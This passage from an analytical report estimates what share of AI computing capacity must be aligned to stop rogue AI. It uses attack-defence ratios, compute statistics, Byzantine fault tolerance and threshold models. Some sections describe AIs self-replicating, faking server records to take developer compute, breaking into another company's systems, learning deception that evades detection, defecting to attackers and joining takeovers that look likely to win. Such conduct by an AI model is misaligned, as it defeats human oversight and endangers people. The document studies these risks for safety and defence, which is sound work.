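By the same estimate, Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent, but that leaves out smuggled chips and foreign data centres they rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes both and estimates about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, roughly an eighth of the world's total, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. Domestic production won't close the gap soon. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that China's Huawei will make less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

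The use of computing power is spread more widely than its ownership. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for the five American developers with the most computing power at the end of 2025. The last column divides each estimate by 16 million, Epoch AI's rough figure for the H100 equivalents then running worldwide.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
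| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38 per cent. The total is uncertain because chips take time to install. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by then, but if installation takes six months rather than three, only 12 million were running and the five had about half. Epoch AI thinks their share was probably under half. The rest went to smaller language-model companies, people running open-weight models, and AI for images, biology, robotics and recommendations.

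These figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the amount of new AI computing power sold each quarter was doubling every nine months. The leading companies' share may also be growing. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power. If they quadrupled their computing power every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80 per cent within five years.

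It is harder to say who serves most AI use, since companies report user numbers and revenue on different terms. OpenAI, with a billion users, is the obvious candidate for use by the public. Anthropic's sales, which mostly reflect paid use, rose from an annual rate of $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Both companies' models also run on cloud providers' own services, which could add as much as 5 per cent of the world's computing power to their total.

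Each of the five developers builds its products mainly on one family of models. Most of the computing power that runs the most capable AI therefore goes to a handful of families, and three of them (OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's) account for 74 per cent of the five companies' total. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, the MIT economists Lo and Zhao (2026) point out that copies of models in the same family share infrastructure as well as weights. They mention that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026. For some purposes, those agents may be closer to one defender than to 10,000.

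Different lineages also share infrastructure. Amazon and Google both rent chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Anthropic rents a whole data centre from SpaceXAI. A failure at one cloud company could disable parts of two lineages, even if their models had nothing in common.

### How much a rogue AI could get

A rogue AI could rent computing power, buy or steal it, or turn the machines it already runs on against their owners.

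Published prices give a rough idea of what renting would cost. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for a data centre with about 300,000 H100 equivalents and part of a second data centre, which is at most $50,000 a year per H100 equivalent. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, while its stock grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents, so it paid roughly $16,000 for each. At those prices, 1 per cent of the 16 million H100 equivalents running at the end of 2025 would cost between $2.6 billion and $8 billion a year. An AI that made $100 million a year from fraud could rent a few thousand, or less than 0.05 per cent.

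Smuggling shows how much buyers can acquire covertly when they have money and organisation. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025, in breach of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about 4 per cent of the world's running total. The smugglers had front companies, warehouses and a large market of willing customers. A rogue AI would have to arrange all this through people, so 4 per cent looks like a generous upper limit on its early purchases. Renting needs no warehouse, which makes that limit a little less certain.

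Theft could in principle spread faster. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a Palisade Research simulation in which one model made 13,000 copies of itself in twelve hours. The simulation assumed weak defences and unlimited targets, and the researchers called the result an upper limit. The best models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware, so finding suitable machines would be a serious obstacle for them, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026).

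*AI 2027 – Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario that branches off from the one by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, has larger numbers, with about 100,000 self-replicating AIs at large by November 2026 and a million in early 2027. A million would use 6 per cent of the computing power that was running at the end of 2025 if each needed a whole H100, or 0.6 per cent if ten could share one. Rogue capacity also has its own mobilisation problem in the scenario. In November 2026, 70 per cent of the escaped AIs are just earning money, mostly for the people who launched them, and only 3 per cent, or about 3,000, have destructive goals.

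For some kinds of harm, the attacker would not need a measurable share. *Small models, big threats* (2026) simulated a range of AI-powered attacks and estimated that ten V100s, an old Nvidia chip, had enough computing power for any of them. Somebody could buy all ten on eBay for a few thousand dollars. These attacks are harmful campaigns rather than takeovers, but they show that a tiny share of computing power can still do damage where attacking takes far fewer resources than defending.

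The largest source of capacity for a rogue AI is its developer. Karnofsky suggests that AIs might find security holes in their company's servers and fake the records, so that they seemed to be working as usual while using the machines for themselves. Lo and Zhao recount a milder case from a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, without first having to buy any chips.

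Suppose, as an extreme case, that a rogue AI took control of every machine used by the largest developer. On figures for the end of 2025, it would have 1.74 million H100 equivalents. If everyone else's AI were aligned, the aligned share would be 89 per cent of all running chips. But many of those chips run recommender systems and other software that would be no use in a defence. If only the five leading developers' chips counted, the other four developers would have 72 per cent. If those four could free a third of their machines in time, the usable aligned share would be 46 per cent.

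In that case, the defenders' best move might be to shut off the rogue's machines rather than outfight it. OpenAI, the largest developer by Epoch AI's estimate, owns very little of the hardware it uses, so the decision could rest with Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud companies. They would have to notice the problem in time and agree to cut off one of their biggest customers.

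## The required share when aligned systems always do their part

If all of the largest developer's machines went rogue, the other four leading American developers might have only 46 per cent of the usable capacity. Whether that is enough depends on the attack-defence ratio, $k$. They would win comfortably if it took half a unit of defence to stop each unit of attack, but lose narrowly if it took a whole unit.

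The general rule is short. Suppose that all capacity is either aligned or rogue, and that all of it takes part. With the world's total set at 1, the defenders have $a$ and the attackers have $1-a$. The defence holds when

$$a \ge k(1-a)$$

Adding $ka$ to both sides gives $a(1+k) \ge k$, so the required share is $k/(1+k)$. The ratios in the table are round numbers that illustrate the pattern, not estimates for any real conflict.

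| Attack-defence ratio ($k$) | Required share | Largest rogue share the defence can stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 99 | 99% | 1% |

A bare majority of aligned AIs is therefore enough only when $k$ is 1 or lower. More generally, an aligned share of $a$ can withstand any ratio $k$ up to $a/(1-a)$. If the largest developer's systems went rogue, the other 89 per cent of the world's running chips could withstand a ratio of about 8. The other four leading developers, with 72 per cent of the five companies' chips, could withstand about 2.5, or about 0.8 if only a third of their chips were free.

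The rule assumes that all the rogue AIs attack together. If they were split into ten groups of equal capacity that attacked at different times and never helped one another, the defenders would only need to outmatch one group at a time. With $k = 9$, the required share would then fall from 90 to 47 per cent, provided the defenders lost little capacity in the earlier attacks.

### What makes the ratio high or low

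The ratio is high when the attacker can choose something that the defenders have to cover completely. One such thing is the moment of attack. A shop that wants one guard on duty day and night has to employ four or five, because a guard works about 40 of the week's 168 hours, while a thief only has to turn up once. AI systems don't sleep, but the chips that keep watch cannot do other work. (If an estimate of the usable share already leaves out chips that are busy elsewhere, that cost shouldn't go into $k$ as well.)

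The attacker also chooses where to attack. How much this raises the required ratio depends on whether defenders can copy a defense from one target to others. Each window in a building needs its own lock, but a single software patch can fix the same vulnerability on a million servers.

Legal limits raise the ratio further. Barten and Martin point out that an army's defensive AI could act abroad but usually not against its own country's citizens, and that a foreign state might treat the AI's actions as an act of war. If a dangerous AI's owner did not want it stopped, perhaps only a police AI could lawfully stop it. Legislators could loosen the rules, but Barten and Martin expect this to be difficult and risky. A powerful AI that ignored the law might provoke such a backlash that it would have to take over the world to continue.

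Irreversible harm has a similar effect. A bank can refund a customer whom its fraud checks fail to protect, but nobody can recall a released virus. Suppose that each layer of a defence stops nine attempts in ten, independently of the others. Two layers let through one attempt in a hundred, which might be acceptable for the bank. Cutting that to one in ten thousand would take four layers, and so roughly twice the effort.

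Controlling the infrastructure a rogue AI runs on can bring the required ratio of aligned to rogue AI close to zero. A cloud company, for example, needs almost no AI capacity to disconnect a rogue AI's machines. This advantage lasts only while the rogue AI depends on machines that others control, and it shrinks if the AI has already copied itself elsewhere.

The ratio can also change with the scale of the effort, even if both sides grow equally. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein explain this with security holes. If the attacker and the defender each find one hole in a large program, they have probably found different ones, and the attacker gets in. If both search thoroughly enough to find nearly all the holes, the defender has patched nearly everything the attacker knows about. The idea comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe, who studied how the balance between offence and defence changes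 as investment grows.

A program with ten holes shows how large the effect can be. Suppose each side finds any given hole with the same probability, independently of the other. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one hole that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds any given hole | Chance that the attacker gets in |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9% |

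Both sides search equally well in every row, but the attacker's chances first rise and then fall sharply. Buterin's hope that everyone will have a superintelligent bug-finder depends on reaching the bottom row. His critics could reply that the world must pass through the middle rows first, unless software companies can use the best bug-finders before attackers do.

### When one weak field is enough

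An attacker that can choose when and where to attack can also choose the kind of attack. According to *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the same AI system can favour attackers in one area and defenders in another, because the balance depends on how people develop, deploy and control the system as well as on the technology. A single $k$ therefore can't describe a whole conflict. Barten and Martin's "single domain theorem" suggests using the $k$ for the area where defence is hardest, since a rogue AI would attack there.

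Suppose that a rogue AI could use engineered disease ($k = 3$), hacking ($k = 1$) or the manipulation of people ($k = 0.5$). The required share could be anywhere from 23 to 82 per cent, depending on what the attacker needs to win and how easily the defenders can move from one kind of attack to another. The average ratio of 1.5 would put it at 60 per cent.

| What a takeover requires | Whether defenders can move between fields | Effective ratio | Required share |
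|---|---|---|---|
| Winning in any one field | Yes | 3 | 75% |
| Winning in any one field | No | 4.5 | 82% |
| Winning in all three fields | Yes | 0.3 | 23% |

The theorem is correct for the top row. If the defenders can see where the attack is coming and send everything there, they need only enough capacity for the worst field. If they cannot move, because a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA is no use against hackers, they need full strength in every field in advance. The requirement is then the sum of the three ratios, and the worst ratio alone understates it.

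It is far too pessimistic in the bottom row, where the attacker has to win in every field. The defenders could concentrate in any one field, so the attacker must be able to beat their whole strength in all of them at once. That takes capacity equal to a third of the defenders' total for disease, their full total for hacking and twice their total for manipulation, or 3.3 times their total altogether.

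So the theorem depends on which fields are sufficient for a takeover on their own. Barten and Martin think that making an extremely deadly biological weapon plausibly is. Their main example is less convincing. An AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again unless people obey. This plan is short, but defenders could stop it by reliably blocking any one of its steps, including the escape, the deception and the access to the weapon, or if people refused to give in. That makes it closer to the bottom row than to the top.

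### The effect of a head start

A rule about shares has nothing to say about who is ready first. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model is almost entirely about that. It has two AIs, a leader that wants to disable its rival and a laggard that wants to prevent this. The attack time is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack, the defence time is how long the laggard needs to put up a defence, and the lag is how far the laggard's development trails the leader's. The attack succeeds if

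$$\text{attack time} < \text{lag} + \text{defence time}$$

If the attack takes 30 days, the defence takes 10 and the lag is 15, the defence is ready on day 25 and the attack fails. If the lag is 25 days, the attack arrives five days before the defence is ready. The time each AI takes to become able to attack or defend makes no difference in the model, because it is the same for both.

Since nobody knows these durations, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put probabilities on them. The three durations can be ordered by length in six ways, and the attacker is certain to win in the four where either the lag or the defence time exceeds the attack time. Someone who expects the lag to last months, and attacks and defences to take days, might give those four orders a combined probability of 92 per cent. But if the attack takes 30 units of time on average, the defence takes 3 and the lag is 15, the attacker's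 chance of success is about 0.3 per cent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that the lag and the defence time are each likely to be longer than the attack time, partly because small investments in cybersecurity seem to favour attackers.

The basic model has no aligned share, but it is easy to add one. Suppose that preparing an attack and preparing a defence each take a fixed amount of work, possibly different, and that each side works at a speed proportional to its capacity. If they start together, the defence is ready in time when $a/(1-a)$ is at least the ratio of defence work to attack work. This is the earlier rule, with $k$ equal to that ratio.

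The defenders need a larger share if they start late, either because they are behind in development or because they haven't noticed the threat. If each job would take the world's entire AI capacity ten days, $k$ is 1 and the required share with no delay is 50 per cent. It rises to 62 per cent if the defenders start ten days late, 77 per cent if they start thirty days late and just over 90 per cent if they start ninety days late. In this example, eliminating a ninety-day delay lowers the required share about as much as cutting the attack-defence ratio from 9 to 1 with no delay.

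#### More AIs, more safety?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a world with many superintelligences would probably be safer than one with a single superintelligence. They imagine that each new superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. Humanity then has a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome if a single AI defeats all the others, whereas if many survive, about 10 per cent of them will be on humanity's side. They prefer the second case. They suggest that people could survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs were aligned, but they don't give a number for it.

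Under the threshold rule, a 10 per cent aligned share is enough only if $k$ is below about 0.11, so that each unit of defence stops at least nine units of attack. If $k$ is 1 and the unaligned AIs act together, a successful defence requires at least half of all capacity to be aligned. Adding AIs then tends to make success more likely if the expected aligned share is above half, and less likely if it is below. If each AI independently has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, the chance of a successful defence is 10 per cent with one AI and under 1 per cent with five equal AIs. If each has a 90 per cent chance, the chance of success rises from 90 per cent with one AI to 99 per cent with five.

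The paper answers that the unaligned AIs need not act together. Small countries influence world affairs by joining alliances, and humanity and its few aligned AIs might do the same. The paper also shows that an attacker's task gets harder as rivals multiply, because it has to divide its resources and beat each of them before they have a defence ready. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has reason to defend rather than attack. But the paper raises the concern that AIs might fight one another in long, indecisive wars, with humanity as a "civilian casualty".

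#### How sure the defenders want to be

So far, a defence either holds or fails. With $k = 3$ it holds at 75 per cent and fails at 74. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that future versions of their model could borrow a tool from economists who study conflict, the contest success function, which turns the resources of each side into a probability of winning. A simple version for the aligned share is

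$$P(\text{defence holds}) = \frac{a^2}{a^2 + k^2(1-a)^2}$$

With $k = 3$, an aligned share of 75 per cent now gives the defenders only an even chance. They need a share of 90 per cent for a nine-in-ten chance and 97 per cent for a 99 per cent chance. The power of 2 is an arbitrary choice. A higher power would bring back something like the sharp threshold, and a lower one would make the outcome depend more on luck. But if losing would be unacceptable, a share that is only just enough in theory is unlikely to be enough in practice.

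The same function can be used to estimate roughly what share of capacity defenders need for deterrence. In the philosophers' model, an AI attacks if it expects more value from attacking than from leaving its rival alone. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 20 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack if it thinks its chance of winning is above 20 per cent, so with $k = 3$ the defenders need about 86 per cent of capacity to deter it. If a failed attack would leave it no worse off than peace, no share short of 100 per cent would deter it.

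### The two-thirds rule from computing

Computer science has a precise answer to a similar-sounding question. Byzantine fault tolerance is the ability of a group of computers to agree on one answer even when some are broken or lying. To tolerate $f$ faulty computers, the group needs at least $N = 3f + 1$ computers in total, so more than two-thirds of them must be honest.

Up to $f$ of the $N$ members may be faulty and never reply, so the group has to be able to decide with only $N - f$ answers. Any two sets of $N - f$ supporters share at least $N - 2f$ members. If all the shared members could be faulty, they could support two conflicting decisions and split the group. To rule this out, $N - 2f$ has to be larger than $f$, which means that $N$ has to be larger than $3f$.

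With four members and one liar, a decision takes three votes. Any two groups of three share at least two members, so they share at least one honest member, who won't vote for two conflicting decisions. With three members and one liar, a decision takes two votes, and two groups of two may share only the liar, who can vote for both.

*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) proposes a system in which several AI models receive the same input and each propose an answer. The system would act only on an answer that enough of them supported. Tolerating one faulty model takes four models and roughly four times the computing power of a single model. The paper cites the Space Shuttle as a precedent. The Shuttle ran four flight computers in step and ignored any that disagreed with the rest. All four ran the same software, so engineers added a fifth computer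 with independently written software in case the four failed together.

The Byzantine bound's honest share of two-thirds matches the threshold rule's result for $k = 2$, but this is a coincidence and doesn't show that a world with two-thirds aligned AI would be safe. The 2 in the Byzantine bound comes from the difficulty of telling who is lying, not from the effort it takes to overpower a liar. In a fight, $k$ could be 0.1 or 99.

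The bound also gives each member one vote, even a model that is a hundred times as capable as the others and might beat them all in a contest of force. And voting works only if the loser has to accept the result. In deVadoss and Artzt's proposed design, each model is isolated from the others, so a faulty one can affect the outcome only through its vote. But a rogue AI on stolen servers can lose the vote and carry on. The protocol doesn't guarantee a good decision either. As deVadoss and Artzt acknowledge, if most of the models have the same flawed objective, they will reliably agree on something bad.

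The result has a more modest use in organising the defenders. Before they can act together against a rogue AI, they may have to agree on which AI is rogue, and the rogue may control some of the systems taking part in the discussion. If they rely on a protocol of this kind, more than two-thirds of the participants must be honest, even if half of the world's capacity would be enough to win the fight.

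Requiring agreement also has a drawback. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a self-driving car's five modules classify an object in the road as a plastic bag. The fifth classifies it as a person and votes to brake, but the car drives on. The rule protects the passengers from one faulty module, but it would also overrule one module that was right. Drexler's scheme, in which a single informer is enough, instead produces more false alarms.

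### When defenders find it hard to cooperate

The threshold rule assumes that capacity adds up, so a hundred small defenders are as effective as one defender a hundred times as strong. “Redundant” AI alignment drops that assumption in its model of a group of AIs of varying capability that restrain any member that turns on humanity. quevivasbien develops the model in four cases.

In the simplest model, a rogue AI escapes only if it is more capable than every other AI, so the chance of catastrophe is the chance that the most capable AI goes rogue. The strongest of a hundred AIs will tend to be more capable than the strongest of ten, so adding AIs helps only if more capable AIs are less likely to go rogue, and does harm if they are more likely to. The share of AIs that are aligned hardly matters here, which is Kokotajlo's worry about the AI at the frontier in its simplest form.

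In the next case, the AIs' capabilities add up perfectly, so a rogue AI escapes only if it is stronger than all the others combined. An AI with a capability of 40 cannot escape from three with 30, 20 and 10, but one with 60 can escape from three with 20, 15 and 5. Adding AIs almost always helps in this case, although it may take many if a few are far more capable than the rest.

A team of $M$ AIs has the sum of its members' capabilities divided by $M^{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ measures how much capability the team loses through imperfect cooperation. At $\gamma = 0$ the AIs cooperate perfectly, at $\gamma = 1$ a team is never stronger than its best member, and the remaining cases lie in between. When $\gamma$ is above 0, adding a weak member can make a team weaker. At $\gamma = 0.5$, for example, an AI with a capability of 10 is stronger alone than with a partner of capability 2, because 12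 divided by the square root of 2 is only about 8.5. The model lets the AIs pick the strongest team and leave the others out.

The last case also gives the attacker an advantage or disadvantage, $\alpha$. The team stops a rogue AI with capability $x$ if

$$\alpha \, \frac{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_M}{M^{\gamma}} > x$$

An $\alpha$ below 1 favours the rogue. When cooperation is free, $1/\alpha$ is the same thing as the attack-defence ratio.

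Suppose that all the AIs are equally capable and that $\alpha$ is 0.25. If the defenders lose nothing by working together ($\gamma = 0$), stopping one rogue takes more than 4 of them. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a team of $M$ counts as only $\sqrt{M}$ defenders, so it takes more than 16. The number rises quickly with $\gamma$, to more than 256 at $\gamma = 0.75$ and more than a million at $\gamma = 0.9$. People who argue for a balance of power rarely mention how well the defenders work together, but in this model it can matter more than how hard defence is.

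#### What the simulations found

quevivasbien simulated the model with guesses for the unknown quantities. Each AI had a 5 per cent chance of going rogue on average, the cost of cooperation was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ had a median of about 0.37, which favours the rogue. Early on, while the AIs were still fairly similar, ten of them kept the chance of catastrophe at or below 15 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With 200 AIs it was very likely to be 1 per cent or less.

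When the simulated AIs had been improving for longer, the chance of catastrophe could easily exceed 10 per cent even with 200 AIs. If each improvement multiplies an AI's capability, small differences in luck grow into large gaps. An AI one standard deviation above the median was about 2.7 times as capable as the median AI in the early simulation, and about 24 times as capable in the later one. The author concluded that using many AIs is a sensible precaution while superhuman AI is new, but may stop working quite quickly.

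These percentages are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, and quevivasbien invites readers to substitute their own. The model also applies to a fairly hopeful world. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that people must already have done well at alignment for such a group of unsupervised AIs to exist, and quevivasbien agreed.

A less obvious weakness is that the formula counts every other AI as a defender, including any that have gone rogue. With 200 AIs and a 5 per cent chance each, about ten would be rogue at any one time, and the formula would count the other nine as helping to catch each one. The post mentions that rogue AIs might join forces but leaves this out of the calculation.

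Even with $\alpha$ fixed, the required share depends heavily on how easily the rogues cooperate with each other. In the example with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, suppose several equal rogues act as a team. If cooperating is as difficult for them as it is for the defenders, the defenders still need to outnumber them sixteen to one, a required share of 94 per cent. The rogues might instead cooperate without difficulty, perhaps because they are copies of one model while the defenders belong to rival companies. Matching two rogues then requires more than 64 defenders, a share of 97 per cent, and matching ten requires more than 1,600, a share above 99 per cent.

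## Unreliable, neutral and conditional defenders

The threshold rule assumes that every aligned system fights for the defence. With an attack-defence ratio of 3, it requires an aligned share of 75 per cent. Real systems will be less dependable. How much this weakens the defence depends on whether a system that fails does nothing, helps the attacker, or waits to see who is winning.

### What "90 per cent aligned" could mean

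If the world's AI is 90 per cent aligned, that could mean one of three things. Nine systems in ten might always be loyal and the rest rogue. Every system might be loyal nine times out of ten and unpredictably disloyal otherwise. Or the systems might all be loyal in nine kinds of situation out of ten and all go wrong in the tenth.

If disloyal systems help the attacker, it makes little difference whether a fixed tenth of systems are rogue or each system fails a tenth of the time, as long as the failures are independent. Either way, about 90 per cent of capacity defends and 10 per cent attacks, so the defence holds easily if it needs three times the attacker's capacity. But if all the systems fail in the same kind of situation, like the museum guards who let through anyone in a restorer's coat, an attacker can create that situation so that none of them defend.

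Karnofsky's *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* describes how training could produce this kind of alignment by accident. Developers catch an early system deceiving them and penalise it, which may teach it never to attempt a deception that somebody might notice. After its release they find and correct further misbehaviour, such as embezzlement, and each correction also makes the system better at avoiding detection. Accidents become rarer and most people relax. The system now behaves well unless it has a very safe opportunity to misbehave, and a takeover that is going well might be such an opportunity. In that case its record in ordinary work would improve every year while its reliability in a real attack stayed the same or got worse.

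Test results are therefore only indirect evidence of a system's reliability, which the formulas below call $q$.

### Doing nothing and changing sides

Suppose first that an unreliable defender does nothing. The defenders then bring $qa$ to the fight instead of $a$, and the attackers still have $1-a$. The defence holds when $qa \ge k(1-a)$, so the required share is

$$\frac{k}{k+q}$$

With $k = 3$ and $q = 0.9$ this is 77 per cent, only two points more than with perfect defenders.

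If the unreliable defenders change sides, the attackers gain what the defenders lose. They now have $1-a$ plus the $(1-q)a$ that switched, which adds up to $1-qa$. The defence holds when $qa \ge k(1-qa)$, and the required share rises to

$$\frac{k}{(1+k)\,q}$$

With the same numbers, the required share of nominally aligned capacity is 83 per cent. Out of every 100 units of capacity, about 83 are nominally aligned, but 8 of those switch and join the 17 that were already rogue. The 75 that remain loyal are exactly enough to stop the 25 rogue ones.

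The defence loses one unit when a defender does nothing. If the defender changes sides, the defence also needs $k$ units to stop it, so with $k = 3$ the damage is four times as great. The table gives the required share for several combinations.

| Attack-defence ratio ($k$) | All defenders reliable | $q = 0.9$, others do nothing | $q = 0.9$, others change sides | $q = 0.7$, others do nothing | $q = 0.7$, others change sides |
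|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 53% | 56% | 59% | 71% |
| 3 | 75% | 77% | 83% | 81% | Impossible |
| 9 | 90% | 91% | 100% | 93% | Impossible |

The impossible entries are cases where the formula gives more than 100 per cent. Since $a$ cannot exceed 1, a defence whose unreliable members change sides can succeed only if $q$ is at least $k/(1+k)$, which is also the required share with perfect defenders (75 per cent for a ratio of 3). Below that level, the defence fails even if every system is nominally aligned. If $k$ is 3 and $q$ is 0.7, then 30 of every 100 units switch sides when the attack comes, although none was rogue the day before. Defeating them takes 90 units, but only 70 remain.

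There is no ceiling if unreliable systems fail only by doing nothing, because in a fully aligned world some defenders would be inactive but there would be no rogue AI to defend against.

Real failures would probably include both inaction and switching sides. If $t$ is the probability that a nominally aligned system switches sides, and the remaining failures do nothing, the required share is $k/(q + k(1-t))$. With $k = 3$ and $q = 0.9$, it is 77.5 per cent if one system in a hundred switches and 80 per cent if five in a hundred do. When $k$ is high, switching matters much more than inaction. With $k = 99$, a fully aligned world can survive if 1 per cent of its systems switch and the rest all fight, but not if 2 per cent switch.

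Designing defensive AI to shut itself down whenever it receives suspicious orders will sometimes remove a good defender, but that is a small loss if it also prevents a few systems from switching sides. The trade is worse if people depend on the system for something else. If a hospital's AI shuts down during an attack, patients may be harmed as much as if it had joined the attacker.

### Systems that stand aside

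So far this report has treated every system as either nominally aligned or rogue, but much of the world's AI may be neither. An AI that designs kitchens might ignore a takeover because nothing in its training gives it a reason to take part. If such neutral systems stay out, the defenders have to outmatch only the attackers. With reliable defenders, the condition becomes $a \ge kr$, where $r$ is the rogue share of capacity.

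Suppose that 5 per cent of capacity is rogue, 15 per cent is aligned and 80 per cent is neutral. The defenders have three times the attackers' capacity, which just meets a required ratio of 3. An aligned share of 15 per cent is therefore enough, whereas the earlier rule required 75 per cent because it counted all non-aligned capacity as hostile.

This result is fragile. If the defenders' reliability is 0.9, only 13.5 per cent of the world's capacity takes part in the defence, and it fails. It also fails if any of the neutral systems join the rogue. One in sixteen of the neutral systems would make up 5 per cent of the world's capacity. If they joined the rogue, its share would double and the required share would rise from 15 to 30 per cent. If they joined the defenders instead, the defence could withstand a ratio of 4 instead of 3. At a ratio of 3, a recruit to the rogue adds three times as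 much to the share the defenders need as a recruit to the defenders adds to their own share. A contest for the neutral systems therefore favours the attacker unless the defenders are at least three times as good at recruiting.

The neutral machines also have to be out of the attacker's reach. A rogue AI does not need to persuade a kitchen-design AI to join it if it can rent or break into that AI's chips, and most of the chips in this world belong to neutral systems. If defenders have to protect those machines as well as their own, the ratio is higher than 3.

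The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, describes another way that neutrality could go wrong. People rely on several powerful AIs to check one another, but each AI separately decides to "go their own way" and stops working for the people it is supposed to obey, without the AIs having to help one another. In one example, one company's model goes rogue, people turn to a second company's model for help, and that one goes rogue too, for its own reasons. Carlsmith points out that anyone who predicts this has to explain why all the AIs would desert at about the same time, since a longer interval would let people deal with one desertion before the next.

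He also argues that defenders may be able to use some neutral capacity. An AI that does not plan, or cares only about the next few minutes, has little to gain from a takeover whose benefits come a year later. It could still search code for back doors or judge whether another AI's proposed action looks suspicious, because these jobs require skill but not long-term aims. In the example, moving a sixteenth of the neutral capacity to such work would give defenders the improvement from 3 to 4 without their having to align any more long-term planners.

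### Systems that join when they expect to win

A conditional joiner would never start a takeover but would join one that looked likely to succeed, so whether it counts as aligned depends on how the takeover is going.

Carlsmith compares an AI deciding whether to go rogue to an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She has an even chance of getting away with it, and would then have to live on the run. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how content she is with her job. The AI would weigh the same four things.

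Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI values the results of a successful takeover at 100, but dislikes the lying and hacking involved enough to take off 20. It values a failed attempt at −20 and carrying on with its work at 50. If $p$ is the chance of success, joining is worth $80p - 20(1-p)$, which exceeds 50 when $p$ is above 70 per cent. If the AI disliked lying and hacking twice as much, it would join only above 87.5 per cent. If it disliked them enough to take off 50 or more, it would never join. Carlsmith does not assume that AIs calculate this precisely, but the calculation shows why an AI that stays loyal during a weak attack may join a strong one.

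The chance of success depends on how many others have already joined. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) sets out sociologists' standard model for such decisions, with a riot as its main example. Each person in a crowd has a threshold, the proportion of the crowd that must be rioting before they join. A radical may have a threshold of zero and start a riot alone. A respectable citizen with a lot to lose may wait until 80 or 90 per cent have joined, when the police can hardly arrest everyone.

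Suppose that ten blocs of AI each have a tenth of the world's capacity, and that each goes rogue once a certain number of other blocs have. If these thresholds run from 0 to 9, the bloc with threshold 0 goes rogue by itself, the bloc with threshold 1 joins it, the bloc with threshold 2 joins those two, and so on until all ten have joined.

If the second bloc's threshold is 2 instead of 1 and the others stay the same, the first bloc still goes rogue, but no other bloc will join with only one ahead of it. If the attack-defence ratio is 3, the nine loyal blocs can easily defeat the rogue one. Raising one bloc's threshold by 1 therefore cuts the final rogue share from 100 to 10 per cent. Granovetter, whose version had a hundred people, remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

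The rogue share can therefore depend on itself. Just after the first bloc went rogue, the share would be 10 per cent in both worlds, so measuring it then would not show which world it was.

Knowing the average threshold would not help much either. In Granovetter's model, the proportion of people who have joined at one moment equals the proportion whose thresholds were met a moment earlier. Suppose a large population's thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25 per cent. If their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 12 points, the riot stops growing at about 4 per cent of the population, but if it is 13 points, practically everyone joins. The more varied population has a few more radicals, which is enough to set off the next group.

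#### When loyalty depends on what others expect

Some groups can settle at more than one level of participation. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* identifies this as the main finding of the economist Thomas Schelling, who studied similar models at about the same time as Granovetter. For example, bank depositors can sensibly leave their money in the bank if they expect others to, but should try to withdraw first if they expect a bank run.

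AI systems could be in the depositors' position. Suppose 10 per cent of capacity belongs to rogue systems, 30 per cent to systems that stay loyal whatever happens, and 60 per cent to systems that will join the rogues if they expect the rogues to win. The ratio is again 3, so the rogue side wins if it has more than 25 per cent of capacity.

| What the conditional joiners do | Attacking | Defending | Result |
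|---|---|---|---|
| Defend, because they expect the attack to fail | 10% | 90% | The defence holds |
| Wait and see | 10% | 30% | The defence just holds |
| Join, because they expect the attack to succeed | 70% | 30% | The defence fails |

Whether the conditional systems all defend or all join the attack, their expectation turns out to be correct. The systems' behaviour before the attack would fit an aligned share of either 90 or 30 per cent. Defence would be certain to succeed only if at least 75 per cent of systems were unconditionally loyal. The original threshold rule gives the same figure, but the test for counting a system as aligned is now much stricter.

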